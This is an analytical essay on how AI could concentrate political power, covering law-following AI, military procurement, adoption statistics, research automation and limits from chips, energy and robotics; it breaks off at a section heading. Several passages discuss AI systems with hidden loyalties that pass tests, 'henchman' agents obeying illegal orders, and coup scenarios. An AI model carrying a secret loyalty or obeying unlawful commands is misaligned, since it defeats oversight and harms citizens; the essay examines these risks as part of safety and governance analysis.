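If the danger is that AI would obey orders a person would refuse, developers could build AI that refuses them too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey those duties. Such an agent would work loyally for its user but refuse illegal instructions. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman" and warn that a government staffed by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny.

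Holding owners liable for their agents' crimes would be less effective in government, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state. Current models can read a statute and reason about it with some reliability, so an agent might look up the law much as an official does. Earlier legal scholars had assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code.

The agents would have duties but not the property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein want for AI. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this legal actorship without legal personhood.

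The training can stop a coup only if it holds even when a powerful person tries to get round it, and if the leader cannot replace the system with a more obedient one. Someone independent also has to check the training, because an AI with a secret loyalty could still behave well in tests. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want that check to happen before AI gets any government power.

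The proposal also depends on the law being clear. If two courts disagree about who won an election, an agent designed to obey the law still has to choose between them. Forethought adds that a leader could use AI to write legal arguments persuasive enough to win over military systems. The leader of an executive coup may also change the law, and a law-following agent would then enforce the new rules. The proposal offers almost no protection against the gradual version, because a company that replaces its staff with AI usually breaks no law.

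Militaries, however, may want AI systems that rarely refuse requests. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes leaked documents suggesting that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for such a system, though the contract language is in dispute. Such a request can have a legitimate purpose, because a public chatbot might refuse to discuss a lawful airstrike, and an army couldn't then use it for planning. But a system with fewer refusals needs a reliable way to tell lawful requests from unlawful ones, or it will stop refusing the unlawful ones too.

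### More than one supplier

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent companies, so that if one company hid a loyalty in its systems, the others' systems could resist. The Pentagon took a step in this direction in July 2025, when it awarded AI contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the Pentagon's relationship with all four companies as intimate, based on records The Intercept sued to obtain.

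Having four suppliers of military AI isn't enough, though. The suppliers would have to control separate forces, so that one couldn't disable the rest, and their systems couldn't share a hidden flaw. The systems would also have to act against a plotter. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a plotter might need secret loyalty from only 10 percent of an army's systems if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Safety rules that require AI to stop when it is unsure could therefore help the plotter.

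Having several suppliers offers little protection against a president who demands loyalty from all of them. It may even weaken a company's ability to refuse. When Anthropic kept its restrictions, the Pentagon could turn to three competitors. A government with one supplier would have had to negotiate, but would also have been more exposed to a secret loyalty. Legal limits that apply to every supplier would avoid this trade-off, because a government couldn't escape them by switching.

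### Voters who keep their power

People would still have votes, and elections can change who governs even when the government is very strong. On 3 November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the American Congress while a Republican held the presidency. They take control of the committees in January 2027, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A new majority in a legislature can limit military AI long before the technology could support a coup.

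But lawmakers also depend on cooperation. According to *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, a commentary published in War on the Rocks before the election, Congress can't itself force a disobedient administration to follow a statute, so it has to withhold money, investigate or impeach. Each of these requires people to act. An official has to stop a payment, a witness has to hand over a file, and guards have to stop obeying a president who has lost office. If AI loyal to the president did those jobs, Congress's votes could have no effect.

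Voters also need time and reliable information. Hadshar thinks that elections every few years could be too slow if AI progresses very fast, and that misinformation and lobbying could distort voters' choices. In an interview with Qureshi, she said that checks and balances developed over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and may not carry over to AI. Formal power is therefore most useful early, while officials and soldiers still do the work that AI could take over.

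### Armies that change slowly

Armies are cautious about new weapons, and a state can't replace its soldiers until it has machines that work and factories to make them. Davidson also expects an automated army to use hundreds of specialised systems to control different equipment, which would make it far more complicated than a crowd of identical robots. Contractors and officers would review the designs. A company that had hidden a loyalty in its main model would have to carry it into all of these systems without anyone noticing, which he thinks might be impossible.

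Slow adoption of military AI helps only if it lasts through a crisis and extends to the units that could carry out a coup. A government that fears defeat may put untested systems into service, and worries about coups could seem theoretical beside a real enemy. A few battalions have been enough for past coups, so an army could keep most of its soldiers and still be vulnerable if the automated units were near the capital and everyone else hesitated.

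The American administration requested $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Drones with human pilots don't remove the check that human cooperation provides, because each pilot can refuse an order. But if one officer could direct a thousand drones, only that officer's refusal would count. Davidson and his colleagues would therefore limit how much military AI any one person may command.

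Slow automation of the army doesn't delay automation in the rest of the state. Software can replace people who read intercepted messages, select tax audits or watch camera footage, without any need for robots. A leader could use such software to censor critics and track political opponents while every soldier was still human.

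## Whether power can shift before most organisations adopt AI

A leader who wants to track political opponents with AI needs only a few agencies to adopt it. The AI Futures Project thinks larger shifts of power could also start with a few heavy users, as long as they include an AI company and a government. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Ding, expect the large effects to come from broad and deep use across an economy. Electricity took decades to reach that level of use.

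The two views imply roughly the following for the next few years:

| | Power follows broad use | A few heavy users are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (how many organisations use AI) | Rises, and matters a great deal | Rises, but matters little |
| Depth (how much they rely on it) | Lags behind breadth almost everywhere | Lags in most places, but not in AI companies and parts of government |
| Final output | Grows much less than speed on single tasks | Much the same, until AI becomes far more capable |
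| Research inside AI companies | Speeds up modestly, because other limits remain | Speeds up greatly |

The two views differ most about research inside AI companies, where the public has the least data. Most adoption surveys measure things about which the two views lead to similar predictions.

### How many organisations use AI

The main American figures on AI adoption come from a Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements therefore counts as a user now, so figures from before the change aren't comparable with later ones.

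On the new question, 17.3 percent of businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that the share in July was about 22 percent, as businesses had predicted the previous winter. If the share kept rising at the same pace, half of American businesses would use AI by the end of 2029.

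So it probably won't take decades for most organisations to use AI in some way. Even health care and social assistance, which includes some of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples of slow adoption, is slightly above average at 27.6 percent. But a clinic that uses AI to write letters counts the same as one that lets AI choose treatments.

Counting businesses also gives small and large firms equal weight. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers, according to TechInformed. In Willison's chart, 41 percent of these large firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18 percent of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers.

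Other surveys give much higher figures. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41 percent of individuals in one survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. TechInformed cites an estimate of 78 percent for firms, weighted by employment, and attributes part of the gap between this and the Census figure of 18 percent to early adopters being larger firms. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32 percent, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as who answers the surveys and what they count as use.

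The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses had paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. ChatGPT reportedly has 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, though a person who asks it a single question in a week counts as one.

### How much they rely on it

Most organisations that use AI make limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds of users relied on AI only to help people with tasks, and 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it. Workers used AI in 23 percent of firms, more than the 18 percent that had adopted it as a business. Some employees therefore use AI without waiting for their employer to adopt it, as the AI Futures Project argued about doctors and lawyers.

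In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

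Many organisations can adopt AI quickly but still make little use of it. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that the share of service firms using AI in the New York region rose from 40 percent in 2025 to more than 60 percent in 2026, but that usually only a small share of their workers used it much. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had taken part in the bank's training programme. Of these owners, 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

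The use of agents is a better measure of how deeply organisations have adopted AI, because agents carry out work over many steps. In an August 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The software company Fullstory's summary of the survey, *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, adds that 37 percent of respondents reported a positive effect on profit, a share that hadn't grown since 2025.

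The agents may be useful even though profits are flat, because firms that all save money may have to pass the savings on to customers. The widening gap between large and small organisations matters more for power. If it persists, AI could strengthen today's largest companies even while spreading slowly through the economy.

### Where programmers' gains are lost

Software is one of the fields where people use AI most heavily, so it offers good evidence on whether faster work leads to more output. Programmers save their changes in batches called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the shared code. The team may later publish the result as a release.

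Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared programmers who started using AI with similar ones a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Their estimates for someone who adopts all of them are:

| Measure | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
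| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The usual comparison, a 180 percent rise in coding activity against a 30 percent rise in releases, slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost before release, because the 180 percent includes commits by agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that these agents can't publish releases, so the researchers calculated no release effect for them. Without these agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, and most of that gain still didn't carry through to releases.

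Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input replaces another, and when it is below one, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. To see how strong this effect is, suppose that one stage of production depends equally on an amount of code, C, and an amount of human review, H. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for output is:

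Output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code without adding any review raises output by only 21 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows why a much faster programmer may hardly speed up a team.

Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps overall on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps during their first three months. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which is the kind an AI company would use to speed up its own research.

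*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Part of that rise was a company-wide trend that may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with co-workers in the same month, which gave a main estimate of 1.46 times. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because the company was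 enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it.

Developers who adopted AI opened 44 percent more pull requests in projects that began in 2022 or later. In older projects the estimated increase was 12 percent, which could be due to chance. This fits the view that established institutions will be slow to benefit, since many banks and tax offices run on old software, while young AI companies have less of it.

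The company also had too few reviewers for the extra code. Its pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers undid more changes than before, but not a larger share of all pull requests. He and colleagues warn that this measure could miss defects and hard-to-maintain code.

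The company therefore got round a bottleneck partly by giving up some human checks. A ministry could do the same to speed up its decisions, and fewer people would then be able to object to them.

The two studies disagree about why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gained sharply more after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model, which they attribute mostly to better models. He and colleagues found that gains grew as each developer used AI more, but they couldn't isolate the effect of new models. When they ran the same test on a month with no model release, they found an apparent effect as large as those for real releases. Heavy users could benefit soon after each release if better models matter most, but even they would need time if the gains come mainly from practice. Developers at the company He and colleagues studied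 took about nine months to double their output.

An AI company avoids some of these losses because it can use a tool in its own research without publishing it or finding customers. But it still needs people to check the code and choose the experiments, unless it hands those jobs to AI as well.

### What AI companies report about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic produced the figures itself, using its own models for the ratings. It has also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

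Both findings could be true. If the 26 percent took people no time and the remaining 74 percent took as long as before, all the work would take 74 percent of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work.

The real gain could be smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude. Claude's share would also rise if it ran extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, but those wouldn't save anyone time. The gain could be larger, though, if Claude speeds up the work that people still lead. Sarma and colleagues add that AI companies may need more automation just to keep up their present pace, so a rising share doesn't necessarily mean that progress is accelerating.

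They also warn that much of the evidence comes from researchers at AI companies, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution, and that the most useful records remain private. Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for those records. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

A company could pull ahead of its rivals without doubling its pace. If it did research 1.35 times as fast as they did for two years, it would gain more than eight months on them. But rivals use AI for research too, so the company's lead would grow only while it had better AI tools or used them better.

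### What would separate the two views

Sarma and colleagues doubt that present adoption data can settle how quickly very capable AI would change society. Rapid uptake suggests that barriers are lower than in the past. The lack of a visible effect on the whole economy could mean that organisations are integrating AI slowly, or that they are still making investments that will produce gains later. People who expect fast change can also argue that today's systems reveal little about future ones. Sarma and colleagues think resolving the question may require observing much more capable systems.

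Evidence from inside AI companies would be more useful. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Stronger evidence would be independent confirmation that a company had doubled its pace of progress for a year while most other firms still used AI for only a few tasks. That would count heavily against the idea that progress must wait for wide use. If AI led most of the research for a year and progress didn't accelerate, that would contradict the step on which the rest of the forecast in *AI 2027* depends.

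Faster research would give a company power only if it used its lead, for example by making a ministry too dependent on the company's AI to refuse its terms. If rivals match the best models within months, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the company might have too little time to do that. But a rival's model couldn't replace the knowledge of staff the ministry had already dismissed.

Sarma and colleagues note that some researchers are especially worried about rapid progress inside laboratories while adoption outside is slow, because outsiders would see little until a company decided to deploy its system. The Census figure could keep rising by less than one percentage point a month while that company built a large lead.

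## How far electricity, chips, factories and robots limit the pace

A company that automates most of its research can still run short of people to judge the results, chips for experiments, or electricity. A shortage slows the company less if it can easily use something else instead.

### How a bottleneck limits output

Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution. The formula for code and human review extends to any number of tasks:

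Output = (Σ wᵢxᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

σ is the elasticity, xᵢ is the amount of work done on task i, and wᵢ is the task's weight. The weights add up to 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents become −1 and output is a weighted harmonic mean, an average that depends heavily on its smallest numbers.

Suppose AI can learn the work of 90 people in a company of 100, and the other 10 do tasks that only people can do. If A is the amount of work done on the first kind of task and B the amount done on the second, and both start at 1, the formula becomes:

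Output = 1 / (0.9/A + 0.1/B)

| What changes | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes its tasks 10 times as productive | 1 / (0.09 + 0.1) | 5.3 |
| AI makes its tasks unlimitedly productive | 1 / (0 + 0.1) | 10 |
| The same, and all 100 people move to the remaining tasks | 1 / (0 + 0.01) | 100 |

In the last row, 100 people do what 10 people used to do, so B rises from 1 to 10. In general the ceiling is (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)), where s is the share of tasks that only people can do.

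A bottleneck can therefore leave room for enormous growth. A company that produced 100 times as much as before would dominate its industry, even though it still needed people to operate. But that growth might take years, because an accountant can't retrain as an electrician in a week, and output stays close to 10 until people have changed jobs.

If the elasticity of substitution between automated and scarce tasks is above one, output has no ceiling. At an elasticity of 2, making the automated tasks a million times as productive multiplies output by about 810,000, because the company can do almost entirely without the scarce tasks. At 0.5, the same improvement raises output only tenfold. The elasticity rises when a company lets software take over checks that people used to do.

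The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of model to AI in 2017. If a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit growth, even if machines do everything else at almost no cost. If machines can do every task, the supply of human labor no longer limits growth, which can accelerate as output is reinvested in machines that produce more output.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

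AI research also has inputs that are hard to replace. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI research keeps getting faster without any growth in the number of researchers, the supply of chips or other outside inputs. Automating all the research wouldn't guarantee this, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

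In their central loop, better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, and that model helps find the next algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so reaching a given level of ability takes about a third as much computing power as it did the year before. Research effort, counting both staff and chips for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year, which suggests that each tripling of efficiency takes a tripling of effort. For the loop to sustain itself, the better AI from one tripling of efficiency has to supply the extra effort for the next.

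Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

1 × e × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is 1 because efficiency and research effort have grown at the same rate. The 6.5 measures how strongly the index responds to efficiency, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The unknown, e, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. It has to exceed 0.15, so each point must make research at least 15 percent more productive.

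To see how close AI companies are to the threshold of a 15 percent productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, and reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

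They therefore judge that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. They also think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and that research gains less than engineering because it needs chips as well as labour. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to 2 to 4 percent per point.

But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the returns seem to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would exceed it. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on a disputed growth rate.

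Shortages could also weaken the loop as it speeds up. People may still have to decide which questions are worth pursuing. More ideas also need more experiments, so if a company doubles its supply of ideas but not its chips, many of the ideas have to wait to be tested. In 2024, experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing, and final training runs used only 10 percent.

Better algorithms may need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability equals its training computing power, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic quality, A. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

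Data is the other possible shortage. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress attributed to algorithms comes from better data. Companies can properly filter internet text only once, though AI might help produce new training exercises. Another study concludes the opposite, that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the data they have.

Progress could also accelerate in some fields and not others. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. But a program that already uses its chips at half their possible speed can become at most twice as fast on them. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that slow when another part of the work becomes the bottleneck. A spurt in software might still give a company better hacking tools or cheaper AI, even if its models were no better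 at running a hospital.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that Cunningham and colleagues mostly combine. AI has to learn to do more kinds of research task, and it has to do them with less computing power. Neither kind of progress can replace the other. A million first-year students couldn't do the work of one outstanding researcher, and an outstanding AI researcher is of limited use if a company can afford to run only a few copies.

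In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies and the ceiling set by tasks that only people can do. He estimates that each doubling of effort raises the ceiling by 3.45 doublings, which is comfortably enough, and the supply of AI labour by 1.07, which is barely enough. Acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of his simulations.

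Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so its 49 percent figure isn't the chance of an intelligence explosion in the real world. His more useful result is that the speed of efficiency improvements accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an acceleration, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much computing power they use to train their models.

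A loop that does not sustain itself can still be fast, but its pace continues to depend on outside inputs, especially chips and the electricity to run them.

### Electricity and chips for more AI

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency projects about 945 to 950 TWh for 2030. The largest AI sites are now approaching a gigawatt. A site that drew one gigawatt all year would use nearly 9 TWh, so the projected growth equals the annual use of more than 50 such sites.

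That is growth of about 14 percent a year. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3 times a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, it would grow almost 400-fold in five years. The two trends are hard to reconcile. Even if AI's share of data-centre electricity rose from a tenth in 2025 to all of it in 2030, its supply would grow only about twentyfold. Chips would then have to do 20 times as much computing with each unit of electricity. Otherwise, utilities will have to supply much more than the agency expects, or the growth in computing will have to slow.

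The delays mostly arise outside the data centre. Developers can build one in two or three years, but the International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight. A company that burns gas on site avoids the wait for the grid but has to wait for turbines, which only a few manufacturers make. Memory is also scarce. AI processors need a fast kind made almost entirely by three companies, which can't expand production quickly because a new factory takes years to build.

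Money would eventually limit the pace too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that investment in AI hardware has multiplied by about 2.5 each year for a decade. At that rate, a country that began by spending 1 percent of its national income on AI hardware would be spending nearly all of its income after five years. The trend can last only if AI makes the economy much larger, or if investors expect it to. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single company can also fund its own growth, using revenue from better models to buy more chips long before the wider economy changes.

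These shortages are more likely to slow the growth of AI than to stop it, and they favour companies that have already secured turbines, memory and a grid connection. Outsiders may have some influence over companies that are still waiting, since a data centre that isn't yet connected needs permission from a utility and often from its neighbours.

### Running the AI that already exists

A company can keep running its present model during a shortage that prevents it from training the next one. It needs only enough chips to run the model, and those are already installed. An intelligence agency that uses AI to read intercepted messages, for example, could keep doing so through a ten-year shortage of turbines.

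The same chips also do more each year as software improves. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that, through better hardware and algorithms, the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls to a quarter of its previous level each year. On that trend, a $1 billion task that few organisations can afford today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, which most could afford.

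This would spread today's abilities widely even if frontier developers never improved on them. It might not spread power as widely, because some uses depend on having better AI than an opponent. A bank that defends its network with a cheap model is still vulnerable to a criminal who attacks it with an expensive one. Genewein and colleagues also warn that more advanced systems may need far more computing power, which would keep the best ones expensive.

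During an electricity shortage, whoever owns the chips decides how to use them. A company could turn customers away and use the chips for its own research. This would slow AI adoption elsewhere in the economy but speed up the company's own progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast could therefore hold for most organisations, while the shortage increases the lead of the few that they leave out.

Existing AI is much more limited in the physical world. It would need human workers or robots to build at a scale that matters to an army.

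### When robots can build robots

An "industrial explosion" is very rapid growth in physical production once machines can make more machines without human labour. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human workers, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, and the limits natural resources would set.

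The first phase resembles the special economic zones in *AI 2027*, and it depends on workers who could still refuse.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that robots would follow soon after AGI. He reasons that software able to do every remote job could also control a robot. Human operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so he thinks the hardware has long been good enough and has lacked only a cheap operator. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This excludes repairs and the cost of the AI, but even a robot a quarter as productive would pay for itself in less than six months.

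Others expect physical work to take longer to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some tasks people do easily, such as walking and picking up objects, are harder for machines than tasks people find difficult, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this to the economist Pascual Restrepo's model of growth under AGI. In Bara's illustration, machines can do all mental work after about 12 years but all physical work only after about 92, and workers keep half of national income between those dates.

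The 80-year gap depends heavily on assuming that computing power grows by 22 percent a year. If it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, machines would take over physical work after about 15 years. That rate is unlikely to last so long either, but the difference shows how unreliable the dates are. The unreviewed note is more useful for its implication that people who do essential physical work would keep some power, through their wages and their ability to strike, even after office workers had lost both.

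Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He replaces human labour with robots and chips and calculates the fastest rate at which the industries could expand together. Output would double about once a year if they reinvested everything, or every 20 months if they reinvested half. With construction delays included, output would still double in well under two years if they reinvested everything. He assumes no new inventions and no superintelligence.

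Industrial growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder estimates that if AGI arrived now, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. During this growth, factories might well employ more people than before. Companies would badly need workers while AI was becoming powerful, so a strike or a refusal to cooperate could still be effective.

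Binder doesn't think a few remaining human tasks would stop the growth. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The 20-fold figure comes from the ceiling formula with an elasticity of zero, the least favourable case. An elasticity of 0.5 would allow 400-fold growth. But the remaining task might be one that takes ten years to learn, such as surgery or turbine blade design.

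In his calculation, ore matters little because mining is only about 1 percent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy without fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants take more capital to build.

Regulation would also cause delays, but Binder doubts that it could stop the growth, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would make its hosts very rich. He calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when estimating when an industrial explosion would begin, but a few years could matter for who gains power, since that is enough time to hold an election and pass a law.

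They are also long enough for one country to overtake another. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and Binder expects military strength to follow production. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments might take the lead in industry even if they lose the race to AGI. A country with slightly worse AI could take that lead if it approved and built factories much faster.

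Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. This is largely right, because Binder's tables describe what industries need from one another and can't be used to predict whether landowners would sell or governments would let robots take their voters' jobs.

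### What wartime production suggests

Emergencies give some idea of how fast industry can grow when governments want it to. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* looks at cases such as mobilisation in the Second World War and the growth of drone production after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the surge in demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. The same speed-up in robotics would double production of four-legged robots every five to eight months and of more established types every 10 to 16 months.

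A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, occasionally as little as six, and more than two years in most Western countries. At first, therefore, new factories couldn't double Western production every few months. To grow that fast, companies would have to run existing factories day and night or convert them, as Ford's competitors and suppliers did with car plants during the Second World War.

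Wartime factories had human workers who could improvise when a part didn't fit, and most of the public supported the effort. Governments could override objections because the enemy was real and obvious. Robots might be easier to make than bombers because they resemble cars more than bombers do. But they need chips and precise motors, and a car factory can't make chips. Epoch AI leaves open whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

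### A solar grid that copies itself in weeks

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder drops his restriction to existing production methods and looks for the fastest possible growth in energy supply. He starts with energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. This limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow, even if nothing else does.

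Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers design them to survive for decades outdoors. Binder's panel, a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, would last one year. Robots would unroll it across the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs light very well, would convert about a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Batteries made mainly from iron ore would supply power at night.

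With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the energy payback time is 10.4 days. If that energy were the only limit, the system could double in about a week. Adding the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and adding delays for processing and construction raises it to 16. Doubling times range from 9 to 23 days across the four designs that Binder compares. Even with 12 days of transport or waiting at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time would be about a month or less.

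Some of the technology is unproven. Manufacturers don't yet make this kind of perovskite cell on a large scale, and engineers have tested the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder, who worked out the design with help from Claude, warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. He is more likely to be right about the broader point that much of the present payback time comes from building equipment to last, and that an economy that grew this fast could accept panels that soon wore out.

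A more serious limitation is that the estimate covers only energy. When Binder makes energy free in his model of American industry, the maximum growth rate rises by only about 30 percent, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. He thinks robots and chips could be even tighter bottlenecks, since they have long supply chains and need advanced manufacturing. Being able to double the grid in 16 days would help little if the robots that install it took a year to double.

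Land would also quickly become a problem. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. A solar grid that started at that size and doubled every 16 days would reach 100 terawatts in about 40 days. At 40 watts per square metre, it would cover 2.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Algeria. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, both of which the panels need, would run out at around the same point. Companies could extract iodine from seawater, and Binder thinks a panel without caesium should be possible. But landowners could still refuse to sell, and a six-month planning dispute would last as long as 11 doublings.

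The estimates rest on different assumptions:

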